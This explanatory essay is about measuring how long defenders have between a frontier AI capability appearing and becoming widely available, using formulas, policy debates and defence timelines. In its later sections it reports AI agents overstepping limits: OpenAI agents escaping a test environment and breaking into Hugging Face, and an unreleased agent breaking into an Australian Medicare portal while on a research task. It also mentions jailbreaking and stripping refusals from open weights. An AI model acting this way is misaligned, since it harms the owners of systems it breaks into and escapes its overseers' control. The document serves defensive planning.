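# How to measure the lag between frontier AI and widely available AI for a specific harm

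## What the lag is and why defenders care about it

The lag between frontier AI and widely available AI is the time from a new ability's first appearance in one of the world's most capable models to its appearance in models that anyone can obtain. Defenders care about the lag because the first appearance can warn them of misuse to come. If a model in one company's data centre can find serious flaws in software today, criminals will probably have a model that does the same before long, and the software's owners have until then to fix the flaws. Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) measured a gap of 93 days for one recent model and 177 for another. Alexander Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports a longer gap, for hacking skills. Both compare test scores.

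A *frontier model* is one of the most capable AI models in existence at a given date, whether or not its developer has released it. Most frontier models are *closed*, which means that they run on machines the developer controls and users receive only the answers. The developer can therefore watch for abuse, refuse a request, close an account or switch the model off for everybody. In June 2026 the AI company Anthropic switched off two models, Fable and Mythos. According to the Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power*, Amazon had told the White House of a way around Fable's safeguards, and the White House put both models under export controls that covered every foreign national. Anthropic pulled them because it found the rule too complex to comply with.

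An *open-weight model* is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. The weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how the model responds. The Manhattan Institute, in *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, notes that any company with servers can offer such a model to customers, and that competition among these hosts pushes the price towards the cost of computing. The developer cannot recall the model after release. Even if it deletes the original files, other people's copies still work, and it cannot see how they are used or stop misuse by closing an account.

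*Safeguards* are measures that stop a model from helping with harm: refusals that the model learns in training, filters on requests and answers, monitoring, and account bans. Filters, monitoring and bans run on the developer's servers, so a downloaded copy comes without them. Refusals are part of the weights, but *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) cites experiments in which small teams with access to the weights removed them cheaply. The paper adds that some measures are harder to undo, such as making a model unlearn dangerous knowledge before release. The French company Mistral published some of its models without any safeguards so that users could test their own moderation. Users of closed models also find wordings that get past the refusals, which is called jailbreaking. Weights can also leak, as those of Meta's Llama did a week after Meta began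 giving them to researchers on request. Eric Rescorla (2026), a security engineer, concludes that preventing misuse by sophisticated users is not practical.

Defenders use open models as well. When OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment in the summer of 2026 and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others to download, Hugging Face fought back with open models because it could not get access to sufficiently capable frontier ones. That account comes from Philip Rathle, an executive at the software company Neo4j, in Cybernews' *Open models promise cheaper AI. But can they keep it secure?*

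### Why a fixed capability gets cheaper while the frontier gets dearer

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, offer a simple model of how abilities spread. A developer spends an amount of money $i$ on the computing that training requires. The hardware of the day turns that money into a number of operations, $b = f_h(i)$, and the training methods of the day turn the operations into performance, $p = f_a(b)$. Combining them gives

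$$p = f_a(f_h(i)) = f_c(i).$$

Chips do more per dollar every year and methods need fewer operations, so $f_c$ rises over time and the same money buys more performance.

The cost of reaching any given performance falls over time, so more people can afford it. This is the *access effect*. Any given budget, including the largest, also buys higher performance, which is the *performance effect*. Suppose a dangerous ability X appears once performance reaches $p_X$. An actor with budget $i$ can train a model with that ability in the first year $t$ for which $f_c^t(i) \ge p_X$, where $f_c^t(i)$ is the performance that budget buys in year $t$. A giant company reaches that level first, then a small firm, then an individual, and by then the company has newer abilities that nobody else has. In this model, the lag between two actors is the difference between their values of $t$.

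The figures that Pilz and colleagues collected are old but show the size of the effect. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over 1,000 dollars in 2017 and 5 dollars in 2021. OpenAI's language model GPT-3 cost at least 4.6 million dollars to train in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to match it for a tenth of that. Meanwhile, the cost of training frontier models rose, with GPT-4 reportedly costing up to 100 million dollars.

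Two things complicate the picture. First, if a task has a ceiling past which extra performance adds nothing useful, actors who trail the leaders catch up completely, and the leaders no longer have a better model to defend with. Second, the basic model lets each actor use only what it can train itself, but when a rich developer publishes its weights, everyone else avoids the cost of training. Pilz and colleagues call that kind of spread immediate and irreversible. Today's strong open models spread this way, and many come from Chinese companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek. In practice, the lag depends less on what an individual can afford to train than on how closely the publishing companies trail the leaders, and on whether they keep publishing.

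In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy researcher Helen Toner distinguishes two kinds of target for government policy. *Frontier targets* are whichever models are best at the moment. A government that wants to know how fast anyone is approaching human-level AI can keep watching the few organisations with enormous computing clusters, because the frontier keeps getting more expensive. *Fixed-capability targets* are abilities at a set level, such as enough skill to help a novice hack the US power grid, and the number of people a government would have to watch for them grows every year. Toner estimates that often only a couple of years pass between when a task needs a world-class cluster and when it runs on a high-end gaming chip. She compares this to nuclear weapons needing less and less uranium, until inspectors had reason to visit anyone with a large enough plot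 of soil.

### Reducing the harm from a capability that has spread

If restrictions on access weaken with time, defenders can still reduce the damage an AI capability does once people have it. Bernardi and colleagues call this *adaptation*, which means reducing the expected harm without changing which AI capabilities exist or how they spread. They borrow the idea from climate policy, which separates cutting emissions from coping with a warmer world.

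In their account, harm from AI happens in five steps. Somebody develops a capability, it spreads to users, one of them uses it dangerously, an initial harm follows, and that harm leads to a wider impact. Their running example is spear phishing, which means sending deceptive messages tailored to particular people. A criminal uses a general-purpose model to write such messages to a company's staff. The initial harm occurs if the messages work and the criminal gets confidential files. If the company makes weapons, the wider impact might be that the criminal sells the files to a state that copies the weapon or learns its weaknesses, and people may die as a result.

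Society can intervene before each of the last three steps. *Avoidance* makes the dangerous use harder or less worthwhile. For example, companies can keep staff names and contact details away from criminals, and governments can credibly threaten punishment. *Defence* tries to make phishing messages fail once they are sent, through staff training, automatic warnings about suspicious mail, and a rule that only a few employees can open the most sensitive files, and only with a colleague's approval. *Remedy* limits the harm after a theft. For example, if the company had put false documents on its servers, the buyer could not trust the stolen files.

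All of these measures take time to put in place. Bernardi and colleagues note that society took decades to act against smoking after its harms were widely understood. They therefore stress the importance of early information and give an example of it leading to action. The American research agencies DARPA and ARPA-H expected AI that finds software vulnerabilities to spread, so they invested in hardening infrastructure against cyberattacks.

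### The adaptation buffer and the nonproliferation debate

Toner calls the time available to defenders the *adaptation buffer*, a limited period "when we know what bad actors will soon be able to use AI for". It starts when somebody can clearly forecast the dangerous ability and ends when the ability is widely available. It is also called the *adaptation window*, which runs from when defenders learn of a dangerous capability to when the relevant actor can use it. The window is useful only if defenders can put the defence in place before it closes.

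She offered the idea as an alternative to a plan published in March 2025 by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang. The plan aims to keep AI that could help cause mass casualties away from terrorists and other rogue actors. It calls for tracking advanced AI chips, guarding model weights against theft, and building safeguards into AI services, including output filters, customer identity checks and mandatory testing. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang don't expect any single measure to be airtight, so they rely on layers. They also argue that rival states can cooperate on this because none of them gains from a terrorist group having stolen weights.

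Toner accepts most of the reasoning behind the plan. She agrees that AI could make it much easier to attack critical infrastructure or release a pathogen, that some people will try, that present defences would not reliably stop them, and that one success could be catastrophic. But she objects to lasting denial of access as the answer. Because the dangerous level of ability is fixed, a regime to contain it would have to reach more people every year, becoming more invasive and less effective.

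Toner reads Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang as wanting to prevent proliferation indefinitely. That is somewhat harsher than what they wrote. They concede that nonproliferation is no permanent solution to malicious use, and they value it partly because it gives policymakers time to make society more resilient. Toner also favours some delay, and she suggests two ways to lengthen the buffer. The first is to push back its end through limited measures, and she approves of developers' current practice of keeping their newest models private while open equivalents follow later. The second is to bring its beginning forward through better forecasting, for example with trials that test how much a model helps people work towards a biological weapon. The two sides disagree mostly about how long restrictions can hold and whether restrictions or defences deserve the main effort.

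The best argument for restriction comes from harms where attack is much easier than defence. Pilz and colleagues give the example of a toxic agent designed with a weaker protein-prediction model, for which even a very capable one cannot easily find a cure. If no defence can be ready in time, a longer buffer only postpones the harm, and they think governments may have to limit the spread of such capabilities in advance. Toner does not claim that adaptation will always suffice, since the buffer may be too short or infrastructure operators too slow. Somebody may also discover a technique that makes models already in circulation much better at hacking, in which case the warning comes too late. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, written by proponents of treating AI as a normal technology, takes her side more firmly and calls nonproliferation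 brittle because it depends on a single chokepoint.

In 2026 companies began to use the lag deliberately. In April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model with such strong hacking abilities that it withheld the model from the public and gave access to selected technology partners under the name Project Glasswing. The University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap* describes the purpose as letting defenders get ahead before equivalent abilities spread. In August, researchers using AI models, including OpenAI's, privately reported severe flaws in PHP, the programming language behind most websites, and the maintainers had two months to prepare a fix. An opinion piece in the Hindustan Times, *AI Saves the Day—and Could Bring Doom Tomorrow*, calls this close to the best case, although Amazon saw someone trying to exploit the flaws four days before they became public, and attackers were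 breaking into systems within days of publication. The piece predicts that defenders will not get two months once an open model can find flaws of this kind. By the end of October people were calling the run of critical disclosures "Black October". Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, described it in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026) as the moment when AI's cyber risks started to materialise.

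### What "widely available" can mean

The buffer closes when the ability becomes widely available, so its length depends on what counts as widely available. *China's AI runs on American chips*, from 80,000 Hours, reports that Chinese models score about as well as American ones did six and a half months earlier. It concludes that people should expect whatever worries them about the most powerful American AI today to come from China about six months later. This is a natural inference, but the actual lag could be shorter or longer.

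An open-weight model may match last spring's closed model on benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models, but give more or less help with a particular harmful task. It may give the same help at a price that is worthwhile for a ransomware gang but not for someone running small frauds. It may be useful and cheap for an expert who can set it up and deal with its refusals, but useless for months afterwards to someone without those skills. Equal scores, equal help with the harm, an affordable price and ease of use for unskilled people can therefore arrive on four different dates, not necessarily in that order. For any particular harm, defenders need to know which of these dates applies to the people likely to cause it, and how long after the warning it falls.

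## Stating the harm, the actor and the time defenders need

After the same open-weight release, a hospital worried about ransomware and a school worried about faked nude pictures of its pupils may have very different amounts of time left to prepare. Anyone measuring that time first has to write down the harm, who would cause it, how often or how widely it would happen, and the defence that would reduce it.

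### Writing down the harm, the actor, the scale and the defence

"AI-enabled cyberattacks" is too broad a harm to assign a date to. Bernardi and colleagues advise choosing one specific use, harm or impact and filling in the rest of the causal chain around it. If the starting point is outsiders getting into a hospital's computers, for example, the chain includes the ways in, such as deceptive emails or a disloyal employee, and the consequences, such as stolen records or cancelled operations. AI helps more with some ways in than others, so each may have its own date.

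Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, found that developers who test models before release routinely leave their assumptions about the attacker unstated or inconsistent. Zhang describes an attacker by six attributes: technical sophistication, prior knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time horizon. Zhang wants developers to specify these before testing starts, as medical researchers publish their analysis plan before a trial. In February 2026, Anthropic said it could not confidently rule out that its model Claude Opus 4.6 would help "moderately-resourced state programs" develop weapons of mass destruction. That statement is about state programs, so readers can infer little from it about how much the model would help one person working at home.

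Most of Zhang's attributes affect one of the dates directly. An actor's money determines when they can afford a model, and their technical skill determines whether they must wait for an easy tool. Prior knowledge affects *uplift*, or how much better people do a task with a model than with the tools they already had. A professional hacker may gain nothing from a model that would greatly improve a beginner's work.

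Scale affects both how much an actor will pay and which defence makes sense. A bank can use offline backups to defend against a ransomware gang, but backups don't protect thousands of people from being tricked out of small sums.

The defence needs a definite end point, such as "Every hospital in the region can restore its patient records from an offline copy within a day." A goal like "Hospitals improve their security" has no completion date to use in a comparison. The *protection time* is the time from the *warning date* to the completion of the defence. The warning date is when the people who must act have good reason to expect the capability.

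### The latest date on a route and the earliest across routes

An actor might get AI help by downloading an open-weight model, getting round the safeguards on a closed service, or using a specialised tool built for the task. Each route opens only once it offers enough uplift, at a price the actor is willing to pay and in a form they can operate. The actor needs only one route, so the date to use is when the first one opens.

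Write $u_r$, $c_r$ and $e_r$ for the dates on which route $r$ offers enough uplift, an acceptable cost and enough ease of use. The actor can then cause the harm from date

$$D = \min_r \; \max(u_r, c_r, e_r).$$

If $w$ is the warning date and $p$ is the protection time, then

$$\text{window} = D - w, \qquad \text{slack} = (D - w) - p.$$

Slack is therefore the date the actor is ready, $D$, minus the date the defence is ready, $w + p$. If slack is negative, the defence arrives that many months late.

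Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, builds a mathematical model of release decisions on the same structure, but adds that the latest date is the right one only when the prerequisites progress in parallel. When steps must happen in sequence, their durations add up. If a criminal can begin packaging a model into a simple tool only after a good enough open model exists, then $e_r$ is the model's release date plus the packaging time.

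Commey also lists routes that a state agency or an organised criminal group might have but a lone novice would not: stealing a closed model's weights, buying access through an intermediary, using a comparable foreign release, or *distilling* the model, which means training their own model on its answers. The date of the first matching open-weight release may be irrelevant for a capable state because one of these routes opened earlier.

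The formula treats a route as permanently open once it has opened. That is right for downloaded weights, but the developer of a closed service can fix a loophole or withdraw the model, so a criminal who gets past the safeguards in May may have lost access by June. For closed services, defenders need an estimate of how long a loophole lasts as well as when someone finds it.

### An invented example

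The numbers in this example are fictional. A company's frontier model shows a dangerous ability in month 0. Defenders learn of it in month 2 and need 10 months to prepare, so their defence is ready in month 12. An open-weight model matches the frontier model on benchmarks in month 4. Running open models for the misuse becomes affordable in month 7, but no open model matches the frontier model's uplift on the harmful task until month 9. In month 12, somebody publishes a tool that novices can use.

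| | Benchmark parity alone | Skilled group | Novices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal benchmark scores | month 4 | – | – |
| Affordable | – | month 7 | month 7 |
| Equal uplift | – | month 9 | month 9 |
| Usable without skill | – | does not need it | month 12 |
| Date that counts | month 4 | month 9 | month 12 |
| Window after the warning in month 2 | 2 months | 7 months | 10 months |
| Slack with a 10-month defence | −8 months | −3 months | 0 |

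The skilled group has three months to attack before the defence is ready, and novices become able to attack just as it is finished. Defenders who took benchmark parity as the end of the window would expect the defence to come eight months late. They might then give up on it, even though it has a good chance of stopping most of the people they fear.

To close the three-month shortfall, defenders need either a defence that is ready in seven months or a warning in month −1, before the frontier model exists. Such a warning would require someone to forecast the ability and persuade others to act on the forecast.

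Now suppose that someone had released a cheap, simple, specialised tool for the same harm six months before the frontier model appeared. The date that counts becomes month −6 for both groups. The tool had already been available for eight months when the warning arrived, so defenders never had a window. The defence comes 18 months late, and holding back the frontier model gives defenders no extra time. The defence is still worth building because it reduces the harm from month 12 onwards, but it can no longer prevent the first cases.

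The example also treats every date as known, and a comparison of averages can be misleading when the dates are uncertain. In Commey's model, selected defenders get the new capability at time zero, and they gain a head start only if they finish their protection before both the adversary's own acquisition of an equivalent and the public release. Commey gives the adversary and the defenders each a constant chance per unit of time of getting there. With yearly rates $\lambda$ for the adversary and $\mu$ for the defenders, and public release after $\tau$ years, the probability that the defenders finish first is

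$$\frac{\mu}{\mu+\lambda}\left(1-e^{-(\mu+\lambda)\tau}\right).$$

Commey's baseline for $\lambda$ is 0.95, an average wait of about 12.6 months. It is an illustrative assumption that nobody has measured. If the defenders need 10 months on average ($\mu = 1.2$) and the release comes after a year, the formula gives them a 49% chance of finishing in time, even though the averages suggest a couple of months to spare. If one early attacker could cause a catastrophe, defenders therefore need far more slack than an average of two months.

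### Is access to a model what holds attackers back?

So far the calculation has assumed that attackers lack only a good enough model. The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think that access to a model is rarely the obstacle. In *AI safety is not a model property*, an essay in their newsletter AI as Normal Technology, they argue that a would-be bioterrorist can already find information about making pathogens on the internet. The hard parts are getting the raw materials, growing the organism without killing it or catching it, and spreading it. In 2025 the newsletter added a more general point, that people may have access to a capability for a long time without using it. Almost a year after "thinking" models came to ChatGPT, fewer than 1% of users used one on any given day.

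Reports on crime give them some support. According to *Agentic AI and the Industrialization of Cyber Offense* (2026), OpenAI finds that malicious users mostly use AI to speed up methods they already know, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre expects only highly capable attackers to get the full benefit of frontier models in the near term.

For harms that need physical work, then, a date calculated from AI models alone will often be too early. The calculation can absorb this by adding a fourth date, $m_r$, for when the actor has the materials, equipment and hands-on skill:

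$$D = \min_r \; \max(u_r, c_r, e_r, m_r).$$

Suppose the harm in the invented example also requires a laboratory, which the skilled group needs eleven months to set up. If the group starts when the open model becomes useful, in month 9, the laboratory is ready in month 20 and the slack is +8 months. If the group hears about the frontier model and starts building at once, the laboratory is ready in month 11 and the slack is −1 month. For a person who will never have a laboratory, $D$ never arrives, and Narayanan and Kapoor are right that a new model makes no difference. For someone who already works in a suitable laboratory, $m_r$ has already passed, so the date of useful AI help again determines $D$.

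The fourth date also shows why their preferred defences can work. An attacker needs everything a route requires, so defenders need to block only one of those requirements. For example, companies that check orders for synthetic DNA can stop an attack that depends on ordered DNA, whichever model the attacker used.

The objection is much weaker for harms in which the model's output is itself the injury. A person who wants fake nude pictures of a classmate needs a few photographs and a program, not a laboratory. The same essay says that open models add substantial risk for non-consensual intimate images but little for automated discovery of software flaws. The judgement about software flaws dates from 2024, but the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes the April 2026 models Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 as showing some of the largest jumps in hacking ability since the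 institute began testing.

Hacking also has few physical steps. In their 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor concede that an attacker does not have to go through the slow process by which organisations adopt technology. They recall that the early internet briefly upset the balance between attack and defence, when 15-year-olds could take down leading shopping sites and search engines. Low use among ordinary ChatGPT customers is weak evidence about people with a motive to attack, and a few skilled people can do the difficult part for the rest. *Agentic AI and the Industrialization of Cyber Offense* predicts that criminals will buy services that write phishing kits and adapt published attacks, without becoming expert hackers.

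Commey's model shows which actors an open release helps most. If a released model gives actor $i$ useful capability $q_i$, and the actor would otherwise have found a substitute at yearly rate $\lambda_i$, then after $t$ years the release has added

$$\Delta C_i = q_i\, e^{-\lambda_i t}.$$

With Commey's illustrative rate of 0.95, a sophisticated group has gained 39% of $q_i$ after a year, because it would probably have found an equivalent anyway. An opportunist with no other source has a rate near zero and gains almost all of it. In biology, the opportunist is also the actor most likely to get stuck at the laboratory stage. Image abuse has no such stage to stop opportunists, so the date of a usable open model matters most for that harm.

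Narayanan and Kapoor's remedy also depends on timing. They put the gap between frontier and publicly available AI at "a few months, not years" and conclude that governments should focus on *resilience*, the capacity to withstand and recover from harm. They explain that the US government is bad at this because resilience needs legislation, money and cooperation between many agencies, all of which are slowed by veto points that have accumulated over decades. If the gap is a few months and building resilience takes years, the slack is negative, and governments would have to start well before the frontier model appears.

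### How long defences take outside software

Fixing a software flaw can take days or months, and Lawfare notes that both developers and administrators must test a patch. Other defences often take longer because they need a new rule and then time for people to comply with it.

DNA-synthesis screening is one of the measures that Toner suggests for the adaptation buffer. Companies that make DNA to order check each order for dangerous sequences and check who the customer is. President Biden's executive order on AI called for screening rules in October 2023. The White House published its *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* in April 2024, and laboratories spending federal research money were to buy only from companies that screened from 26 April 2025. The first binding date was therefore 18 months after the executive order, and the rule did not cover people spending their own money.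 Nine days after the binding date, President Trump ordered his science office to revise or replace the framework. In the invented example, a defence that took 18 months would be 11 months late for the skilled group, or just in time if the group also had to start building a laboratory in month 9.

Laws against abuse take a similar time. Senators introduced the TAKE IT DOWN Act, the US law against publishing non-consensual intimate images, including AI-made ones, in June 2024, and President Trump signed it in May 2025. Publishing such images became a federal crime immediately, 11 months after the bill was introduced. Platforms had until May 2026, 23 months after the bill was introduced, to set up a system for removing the images within 48 hours of a victim's request. Bernardi and colleagues cite a 2023 report that people were already making such images with open models, so both delays are longer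 if measured from that warning.

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, which sets security requirements for digital products, is slower still. The European Commission proposed it in September 2022, and the version adopted in 2024 applies its main duties from December 2027, more than five years after the proposal. *Certifying Ghosts* (2026) argues that it may miss the threat even then. A full reading of the regulation found that it mentions artificial intelligence only to refer to another law, the AI Act, and never treats AI as something an attacker might use. A law's start date counts as the end of the protection time only if the law deals with the harm in question.

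Defences that depend on new habits or a new idea of who is responsible take longest. The response to smoking was slow, and the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* gives the example of transport safety, for which society has had over a century to develop standards. In the early decades of the car, people did not think safety was the manufacturer's job. Neither response had a deadline, so these cases are poor estimates of what an urgent effort could achieve, but no adaptation window for AI is anywhere near as long as these responses took.

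Protection times also vary between defenders. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) observes that organisations with outdated security often cannot solve the problem by hiring, because there are too few security specialists. A single protection time for "hospitals" would hide the difference between a rich teaching hospital that finishes in three months and a rural clinic that needs two years, and attackers can choose to target the clinic. Restricting a model can also lengthen protection times if the defence depends on using it. Commey finds that withholding a model delays defenders more than adversaries whenever the adversaries find substitutes faster.

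Governments can start some defences now, without waiting for a warning about AI. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that screening DNA orders and tracking dangerous materials help against biological attacks of any origin. In the invented example, a ten-month defence that began four months before the warning would be ready in month 8, one month ahead of the skilled group.

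## When a capability first exists and when defenders learn of it

The invented example assumed the warning came in month 2. For a real harm, that date is hard to find because "defenders know" can mean anything from one engineer reading a test result to a thousand hospital managers agreeing to spend money.

### Five dates between a capability and a warning

1. A model can do the task, given good instructions, suitable tools and enough computing time. Perhaps nobody has tried yet.
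2. The developer measures the ability, usually with a test built for the purpose.
3. The developer tells selected defenders, as Anthropic did when it gave chosen partners Claude Mythos Preview.
4. The public hears of it.
5. The people who must carry out the defence believe it firmly enough to act.

The dates can come in a different order. An attack can reveal a capability to everyone before the developer has measured it, and a good forecast can convince people that a capability is coming before any model has it.

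Which of them sets the warning date depends on who has to act. If twenty software companies can fix the problem, the warning comes when those twenty hear of it. If every clinic in a country has to act, the clinics' warning cannot come before the public announcement, even if the companies were briefed privately. It may come much later, because a company that calls its own model dangerous also profits from looking advanced. A clinic manager has good reason to expect the capability once they, or somebody they trust, can check the evidence. If the manager then takes two months to decide, those months belong in the protection time, and counting them in the warning date as well would subtract them twice.

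Write $x$ for the date on which the capability first exists. With $D$ for the date on which the actor can cause the harm and $w$ for the warning date, as before,

$$D - w = (D - x) - (w - x).$$

Defenders lose a month of preparation time for every month between when a capability first exists and when they learn of it. Published gaps between closed and open models don't show this loss, because they usually run from one release to another. Suppose a company uses a model internally for three months before releasing it, and an equally useful open model comes out six months after that release. The capability becomes widely available nine months after it first exists. Defenders who learn of it on release day have six months to prepare, and those who learn of it two months later have four.

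### Models at work before release

Developers finish training models well before they release them. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023, and for most of those seven months only its staff and some invited testers and partners knew what the model could do. Companies now also use unreleased models internally as *agents*, which carry out long tasks with little supervision. These agents may run with fewer safeguards than the version customers get, so a new capability can cause damage before anyone outside the company knows about it.

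Outsiders can do little to measure a capability sooner. SaferAI, a nonprofit that evaluates AI risks, tried to test Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 on a set of hacking tasks. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, the model refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish. Safeguards should produce such refusals, but as a result an outside tester needs the developer's help to learn what the model could do without safeguards.

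GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, refused none of SaferAI's hacking or sensitive biology tasks, so refusals did not hinder the tests. But testers who have to wait for the weights get them on the same day as everyone else. Z.ai published no safety framework for GLM-5.2. When the developer of an open model releases no test results, public measurement starts at about the same time that misuse becomes possible.

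### Abilities that testers find after release

A developer can also test on time and still miss an ability, because what a model can do depends on what people build around it. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) surveyed techniques that improve a finished model, including better instructions, access to tools, programs that split a task between copies of the model, ways of choosing the best of many answers, and a little extra training on well-chosen data.

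To compare such different techniques they defined the *compute-equivalent gain*. Take a model trained with an amount of computing $C$, and apply the technique. Then estimate $C'$, the computing that a model without the technique would need in training to perform as well. The gain is

$$\text{CEG} = \frac{C'}{C}.$$

One example is Toolformer, a small model that researchers taught to use a calculator, a search engine and a few other tools. It beat GPT-3 on tests of facts, arithmetic and dates, although GPT-3 had taken roughly 20 times as much computing to train. The extra training took about 0.1% as much computing as Toolformer's original training. Most of the techniques in the survey had a gain above 5, and the extra training typically took less than 1% as much computing as the original.

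The general point has held up better than the individual figures, which are rough. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own, and the researchers whose papers they drew on had reasons to pick tests that made their techniques look good. For the instruction to reason step by step, Davidson and colleagues first estimated a gain above 9, then got much lower numbers from another set of models. The techniques are also old, and developers now build many of them into their products.

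The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) later compared the strongest models in a minimal setup with the strongest agents that outside developers had built by adding software to such models. On a standard set of programming tasks, the gap was widest in late 2024, when the added software raised average success by almost 40%. Historically, a new model in the minimal setup performed worse than the best agent built on the previous generation, so someone who tested only the bare model would have seen no advance on what people already had. The gap had narrowed in AISI's most recent comparison, but AISI could not tell whether the added software had stopped mattering or the test had become too easy to show a difference.

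Testers can also miss an ability simply because their computing budget allows too few attempts. Suppose a model succeeds at a harmful task in 2% of attempts, independently each time. AISI normally runs each task ten times per model. The chance that all ten attempts fail is $0.98^{10}$, or 82%, so a tester would usually record that the model cannot do the task. An attacker who makes 100 attempts succeeds at least once with probability $1 - 0.98^{100}$, or 87%. This matters most where a failed attempt wastes little time or money and the attacker can easily recognise a success, as with much of hacking. It matters much less in a laboratory, where every attempt uses up weeks and materials.

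Davidson and colleagues conclude that developers should test with the best available techniques and still treat the result as a lower bound. They also recommend a *safety buffer*, which means starting protective measures at a lower level of ability than the one that causes concern. A developer could, for example, lower the success rate at which it counts a dangerous task as passed. AISI also acknowledges that it may generally underestimate the most that models can do.

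When a capability is discovered late, the developer can still restrict a closed model but cannot recall downloaded weights. If somebody publishes a technique that gives a downloaded model a dangerous ability, the actor's date and the warning date nearly coincide, so defenders have almost no window unless they anticipated the ability.

### Warnings that come before the capability

Toner's adaptation buffer can begin before any model has the ability in question. Her example is the safety findings OpenAI published in February 2025 for Deep Research, a tool that searches the web and writes reports. OpenAI wrote that several of its biology tests showed its models were "on the cusp of being able to meaningfully help novices create known biological threats". Toner took this as a sign that the buffer for that ability had already begun and that work on defences should start.

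In July 2025 OpenAI released ChatGPT agent and treated it as "High" in biology and chemistry, a level that requires stronger safeguards under the company's own risk rules. OpenAI said it applied the label as a precaution and had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. Recording July 2025 as the date the capability first existed would therefore misread the announcement, which establishes only when OpenAI issued the warning.

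Starting work at the February statement instead of the July one would have given defenders five more months. A defence that took 18 months, as the US rule on screening DNA orders did, would have been ready in August 2026 instead of January 2027. But the February statement gave no date and named no one who should act on it. The screening framework, the most obvious defence, was also under revision from May 2025.

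Trends can supply a date where a statement like OpenAI's does not. AISI measures hacking ability by the length of the tasks that models complete half the time, where length means how long a human expert would need. That length grew from under ten minutes in early 2023 to over an hour by mid-2025. If it is $h_0$ today and doubles every $T$ months, models reach a task of length $h^*$ after

$$t = T \log_2 \frac{h^*}{h_0}$$

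months. AISI put $T$ at roughly eight months and called this an upper bound. A forecaster in mid-2025 who worried about an attack that takes an expert eight hours would have counted three doublings from one hour, which makes 24 months and points to mid-2027. With a doubling time of four months the same sum gives mid-2026. Since eight months was the slow end of the estimate, the forecaster should have prepared for something earlier than mid-2027.

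Such a date could be too early or too late. Models can do some eight-hour tasks before they can do half of them, and an attacker can retry, so the ability may arrive earlier. But AISI's tasks are exercises, and the ability to attack a real network with people watching it may arrive later. A smooth trend also doesn't predict jumps like the one AISI found in the models of April 2026. AISI asks readers not to treat its report as a forecast.

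Some early warnings will be wrong. A hospital that prepares for an attack that never comes has spent money it needed elsewhere, and it may ignore the next warning. How early to act on a warning should therefore depend on the defence. Offline backups are useful against any ransomware, so a hospital loses little by setting them up in response to a weak forecast. An expensive measure that helps against only one AI-enabled attack needs better evidence.

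### The Medicare breach of June 2026

On 18 June 2026, US time, an unreleased OpenAI agent got into non-public files on a website that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. OpenAI had given the agent a research question about public medical spending as part of an evaluation. Nobody had asked it to break in, so this was an incident rather than misuse. The case is useful because the records show, almost to the hour, how long defenders took to learn of it.

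Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the sequence of events from emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament. OpenAI's agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from another Australian health body. It then went to the Medicare site, where it read parts of internal program files and settings, listed files, and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patient records. The deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the impact "relatively minor", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*.

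| What happened | Date in Australia | Days after the breach |
|---|---|---|
| The agent gets in | 19 June | 0 |
| OpenAI's security team has documented the breach | by 12 August | 54 |
| OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency in charge | 10 September | 83 |
| Agency staff read the email | 11 September | 84 |
| Agency staff confirm the flaw | 15 September | 88 |
| The prime minister's office learns of it | 19 September | 92 |
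| The prime minister tells the public | 24 September | 97 |

(Counting from 18 June, the American date, to 10 September gives the figure of 84 days for the email. In elapsed time it was 83.)

The longest delay came before OpenAI knew about the breach. The Straits Times reported in *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* that the company found it while reviewing old training incidents, after its agents had broken into Hugging Face. Without that more visible accident, the breach might have gone unnoticed for longer. The review covered billions of runs, which helps explain how a developer can have evidence of a breach without knowing it.

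The next 29 days are harder to excuse. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026) reports that OpenAI wanted to establish more facts before notifying Australia. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised to the inquiry and said that informing people is better "even with partial information". The Australian side then lost several more days. OpenAI had written to an address meant for tips from the public, which the agency checked once a day, and almost 36 hours passed before the message was seen. Coker (2026), in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*, reports that the notice reached the national cyber security centre on 15 September. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, also wanted to know why government systems had not detected the intrusion.

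The warning date for this flaw is 11 September, when somebody who could fix it first read about it. The repair took comparatively little time, since the agency was already strengthening the site on 14 September, a day before it confirmed the flaw. The warning about the broader danger, that AI agents break into websites nobody told them to attack, came earlier, because the Hugging Face break-in had been in the news since July. Services Australia could not have learned from that news which of its systems was weak, but it could have looked for old ones. The minister asked for the data to move from the outdated portal to a better-protected government platform only after the breach.

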